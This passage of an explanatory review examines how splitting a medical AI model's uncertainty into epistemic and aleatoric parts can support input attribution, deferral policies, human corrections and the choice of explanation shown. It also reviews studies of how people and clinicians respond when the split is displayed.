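Feature attribution divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) extends this to the variance of an ensemble's predictions. If each network's prediction is a common starting value plus a contribution $e_i$ from each input $i$, the variance across networks is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)=\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(e_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j),$$

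so one can assign the disagreement to single inputs and to pairs.

For the patient above, suppose the starting value is 0.5 and all the inputs except the platelet count together add 0.20 in every network. The platelet count must then add 0.29, 0.25, 0.20, −0.30 and −0.44 in the five networks. These contributions average zero, so an ordinary explanation of the 70% would give the platelet count no importance. But their variance is 0.094, which is the entire epistemic part.

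The pairs matter because differences between networks on individual inputs can cancel. Suppose one network adds 0.2 for age and subtracts 0.2 for weight, and another does the reverse. Their predictions are identical, so there is no epistemic variance. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which proposes several measures for evaluating such attributions, uses a simpler method that keeps only the variances of single inputs. In this example, that method would assign 0.04 to each input despite the identical predictions.

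### Which inputs drive the noise

In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) explain the aleatoric uncertainty of models that predict a number. They add a noise output to a network already trained on squared error, train the network further, and then apply a standard attribution method to the noise output instead of the prediction.

One such method is SHAP, which adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. Suppose the predicted variance in the length of a hospital stay is 4 squared days for a typical patient, 9 if the scan is missing, 6 if the patient is old, and 15 if both are true. The missing scan adds 5 if it comes first and 9 if it comes after age, so its share is the average, 7. Age adds 2 or 6, so its share is 4. The two shares add up to 11, the full increase from 4 to 15.

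Iversen and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they chose which inputs controlled the noise, and on real tables and images. In most settings, the simple method did better than two more complicated ones, CLUE and InfoSHAP. CLUE searches for a similar input with lower uncertainty, and InfoSHAP trains a second model on the first one's squared errors. In one test, which can also be run on real data where nobody knows the true causes of noise, they disturbed the three inputs ranked as most important and checked whether the variance estimates then tracked the actual errors less well.

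The explanation cannot be better than the noise estimate. If most of that estimate is the network's error, as in the earlier hospital-stay example, a doctor would mistake an explanation of that error for an explanation of noise.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) presents an early method for attributing both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to inputs. It also suggests that if the noise depends strongly on an input, that input probably interacts with something nobody measured. A doctor might guess what the missing measurement is, but the attribution doesn't identify it.

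### Which diagnosis is in doubt

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the mutual information among the classes. Let $\mu_k$ be the average probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ its variance across the sampled networks. The entropy curve bends more sharply where probabilities are small, with a curvature of $1/\mu_k$, so the networks' disagreement about class $k$ lowers their average entropy by about

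$$C_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

The sum of these terms over the classes approximates the mutual information in nats. Dividing by $\mu_k$ gives more weight to disagreement about rare diagnoses. If half the networks give severe disease a probability of 1% and half give 11%, the variance is 0.0025 and the contribution is 0.021. For a class with an average probability of 60%, the same variance would contribute only 0.002.

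Toure and Stephens tested ten deferral policies on photographs of the back of the eye. The model assigned each photograph one of four grades of diabetic retinopathy, and patients with the upper two grades need treatment. Each policy deferred the images with the highest scores. The miss rate is the share of images truly in the upper two grades, among those not deferred, that the model placed in the lower two.

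| Score used to choose images | Average miss rate over all levels of coverage | Miss rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the highest probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Entropy (total) | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Variance, all grades | 0.457 | 0.341 |
| Variance, upper grades, sum | 0.650 | 0.409 |
| Variance, upper grades, larger of the two | 0.606 | 0.379 |
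| Mutual information of each upper grade against the rest, sum | 0.452 | 0.367 |
| $C_k$, upper grades, sum | 0.327 | 0.321 |
| $C_k$, upper grades, larger of the two | 0.285 | 0.302 |
| Confusion between lower and upper grades | 0.416 | 0.335 |

The last policy looks for images on which the networks trade probability between a grade that needs treatment and one that doesn't.

With entropy, the average miss rate is much higher than the rate at 80% coverage, so deferring more images must have raised it. This can happen when a policy defers diseased images that the model grades correctly. If the model keeps 100 diseased images and misses 30, deferring 20 of the 70 it grades correctly raises the miss rate from 30% to 37.5%. $C_k$ probably avoids this because it gives more weight to disagreement about severe disease when the average probability of severe disease is low, and a miss is likely in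 those cases.

None of the ten policies uses the obvious alternative of deferring the images graded as safe that have the highest average probability of severe disease. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from measuring epistemic uncertainty and how much from looking at the right grades.

The best policy also depended on how the researchers sampled the networks. With Monte Carlo dropout, the confusion score had an average miss rate of 0.197. The larger $C_k$ had 0.419, hardly better than mutual information at 0.425. The confusion score also did best with an ensemble of five networks.

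Two kinds of error on the most severe grade are more relevant to explaining a deferral. The mutual information was 0.024 nats when the model classified these eyes as healthy and 0.027 when it placed them one grade too low, so a doctor who saw only those figures would treat the errors alike. But the grades' contributions to that uncertainty differed between the two errors. In the eyes classified as healthy, most of it concerned the lower of the two treatable grades. That would at least warn a doctor that the patient might need treatment, although the grade is wrong.

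### Letting a person correct the model

A doctor who knows which part of the model's reasoning is doubtful might correct that part instead of taking over the whole case. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this on text. As in the earlier design with separate heads for noise and error, its model predicts an overall rating from concepts that a person can understand, and learns aleatoric uncertainty from annotators' disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty is now the variance among five heads that each predict the concepts.

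The researchers replaced the most uncertain concepts with their correct labels and measured the gain in accuracy. On restaurant reviews, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when they chose concepts by epistemic uncertainty and by 18.7 points when they used aleatoric uncertainty. On a second set of reviews, the gains were 2.1 and 19.1 points. They suggest that annotators disagree most about the concepts that matter most to the rating, and recommend that people spend their limited time correcting those.

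This recommendation goes further than the experiment, because no person made the corrections. The correct labels came from the datasets, and a language model had produced those in the second dataset. A concept has high aleatoric uncertainty when people who read the text can't agree on it or can't tell. About three-quarters of the annotations for restaurant noise level were "unknown". The large gain therefore depends on having a correct answer in the cases where a human reader is least likely to have one. The description of the experiment also refers to replacing the top five concepts, but the restaurant dataset has only four. Replacing all four would give the same gain regardless of how they were ranked.

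A doctor could do better than these readers by getting new information, such as a test result. The equivalent for a restaurant review would be asking the person who wrote it.

### Deciding which explanation to show

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the split to choose how to explain the prediction itself. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the usual explanation and state that the model lacks training on such cases. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they show a counterfactual, here the most similar training case with a different outcome. If both are low, they use SHAP to show which features mattered most.

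The reasoning is that an explanation of a prediction describes the model, and the model's behaviour means little where it had no training data. Where outcomes are mixed, a similar patient with the opposite outcome should be easy to find, but feature importances may change a lot with small changes in the input. The importances should be stable where outcomes are clearly separated.

Zhu and colleagues checked this on ten small datasets with three ways of estimating the split. With a nearest-neighbour method, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals on every dataset, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. The method nearly guarantees this result, because it assigns high aleatoric uncertainty to cases that have neighbours with different outcomes. With an ensemble of decision trees, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30, so on some datasets the rule would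 choose the wrong explanation more often than not.

The results for SHAP were also mixed. Importances generally became less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rose. If the epistemic part identifies cases where the aleatoric estimate is unreliable, removing the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty should strengthen the relationship between aleatoric uncertainty and instability. With nearest neighbours, removing them strengthened it on eight datasets and made no difference on the other two. With the ensemble, it became stronger on four datasets and weaker on five. Most hospitals would probably use an ensemble, so I would not yet use its epistemic estimate to choose which explanations a doctor sees. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether people prefer or understand the chosen explanations.

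### Two experiments with house prices

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. They recruited US residents online, 80 for each of two experiments, and asked them to estimate house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the local income. Participants made an estimate, received a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimate. The measure of reliance was

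$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{revised estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{middle of the AI's range}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who starts at \$400,000, sees a range centred on \$500,000 and moves to \$470,000 has a weight of 0.7.

In the first experiment, each participant estimated 12 prices. Half learned that the width of the range came from "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). A tutorial explained the term and how to reduce that kind of uncertainty, and only people who passed a comprehension test continued. Participants relied less on the advice as the range widened, but the type of uncertainty made no significant difference. When the uncertainty was 50% and the first estimate lay outside the range, the fitted weights were about 0.71 for data uncertainty and 0.62 for knowledge uncertainty. Reliance fell more steeply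 for knowledge uncertainty, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

In the second experiment, all participants learned about both types of uncertainty and estimated 16 prices. One group saw only the range, while the other also saw a level for each type, from "very low" to "very high". The average weights were 0.475 without the split and 0.446 with it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.315). Within the group that saw the split, reliance fell as either type increased, and the two types did not have significantly different effects at any level. The average weight was 0.88 when both were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. Some of this decline could be a response to the wider range, which participants could also see.

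The split seemed to make people reject the advice outright more often when one type of uncertainty was high. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values were 0.026 for aleatoric and 0.053 for epistemic uncertainty. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

Holstein and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the extra rejections were wise, but the way they simulated the advice gives some indication. In the first experiment, the error in the midpoint of the range depended on the amount of uncertainty but not on its type, so people were right to treat the types alike. In the second, the error grew with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty. On average, participants did not discount the advice more when epistemic uncertainty was high, though they could have gained by doing so.

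People also changed their first estimate less when it already lay inside the AI's range. A wider range contains more first estimates, so a very uncertain model can seem to confirm whatever a person already thinks. A doctor with an early hunch could read "between 26% and 99%" as support for it.

### Clinicians and other users

Clinicians do seem to care about the difference when they see it in example scenarios. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, presented one scenario with aleatoric uncertainty and one with epistemic uncertainty, without using either term. Of the clinicians surveyed, 59.8% said they would review the two cases in fundamentally different ways, and 22.7% said they would treat them the same.

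| What the clinician would like to see | Aleatoric scenario | Epistemic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation from the system | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The survey recorded stated preferences, so it doesn't show that either display leads to better prescriptions. Even for the epistemic scenario, fewer than half of respondents wanted the system to abstain. Expertise may explain the contrast with the house-price experiments, since a clinician knows what to do about an unfamiliar patient and a member of the public has no particular response to "knowledge uncertainty: high". The contrast may also arise only because the survey asked people what they would do, while the experiments observed what they did.

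Studies of uncertainty displays that don't separate the two types have had mixed results. Holstein and colleagues cite three experiments in which uncertainty information improved performance, and another in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not significantly improve their decisions. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), one reason for such null results is that people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing it was unsure didn't help them. The paper also cites a study in which people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged but were no more accurate.

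More detail can even reduce checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the model more often, apparently without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have used the display instead of checking other sources. A detailed deferral message could have the same effect on a doctor, who might investigate the platelet count and overlook a problem that all the networks missed.

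### Whether to show the split

The best argument for showing the split is that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different next steps. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends managing the risk when uncertainty is aleatoric, and collecting data or consulting an expert when it is epistemic. It warns that heatmaps meant to draw a doctor's attention to difficult parts of an image often reflect gaps in the training data, so the doctor may mistake these gaps for a medically complex case. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted plain admissions of ignorance, complaining that "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

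But a doctor who reads that the aleatoric part is "irreducible" has a reason not to order a test like the one that helped in case A. The description "not explained by the information the model received" is longer but true, and it prompts the doctor to ask what other information is available.

The numbers can also look more exact than they are, since the split depends on the loss, the method and the number of networks. Verbal levels avoid the decimals but can hide which part is larger. Holstein and colleagues defined "very high" separately for each type, as the top quarter of its own values, so a "very high" epistemic part could be smaller than a "high" aleatoric part. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* suggests showing a patient's score beside the minimum, maximum and middle half of the scores in the training data. This gives the doctor a sense of scale, but two scores would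 mean two sets of figures to read.

That extra reading is a drawback. Participants in the second house-price experiment had to complete a four-part tutorial before they could start, and those who failed the comprehension tests could not go on to the task. Holstein and colleagues suggest showing the overall uncertainty first and the two parts on request. They also suggest showing epistemic uncertainty alone when a case involves a rare disease, so that the doctor consults other experts. The evidence for this second suggestion is weak because it rests on the steeper decline in reliance, which could have been due to chance.

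For a deferred patient, I would put the range of predictions and the suspected cause on the first screen and leave the bits for a second one. I am still guessing that this would help, since none of these studies compared clinicians' decisions on deferred cases with and without the split. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has a design one could adapt. Its participants check factual claims with an AI's help and see an explanation of its uncertainty, of its verdict, or of neither. They then choose between using the AI's answer and doing more research, and report what they based the choice on. A hospital could run the same comparison with the three messages for the relapse patient, and record whether the doctor ordered the scan and whether the final prediction was right.
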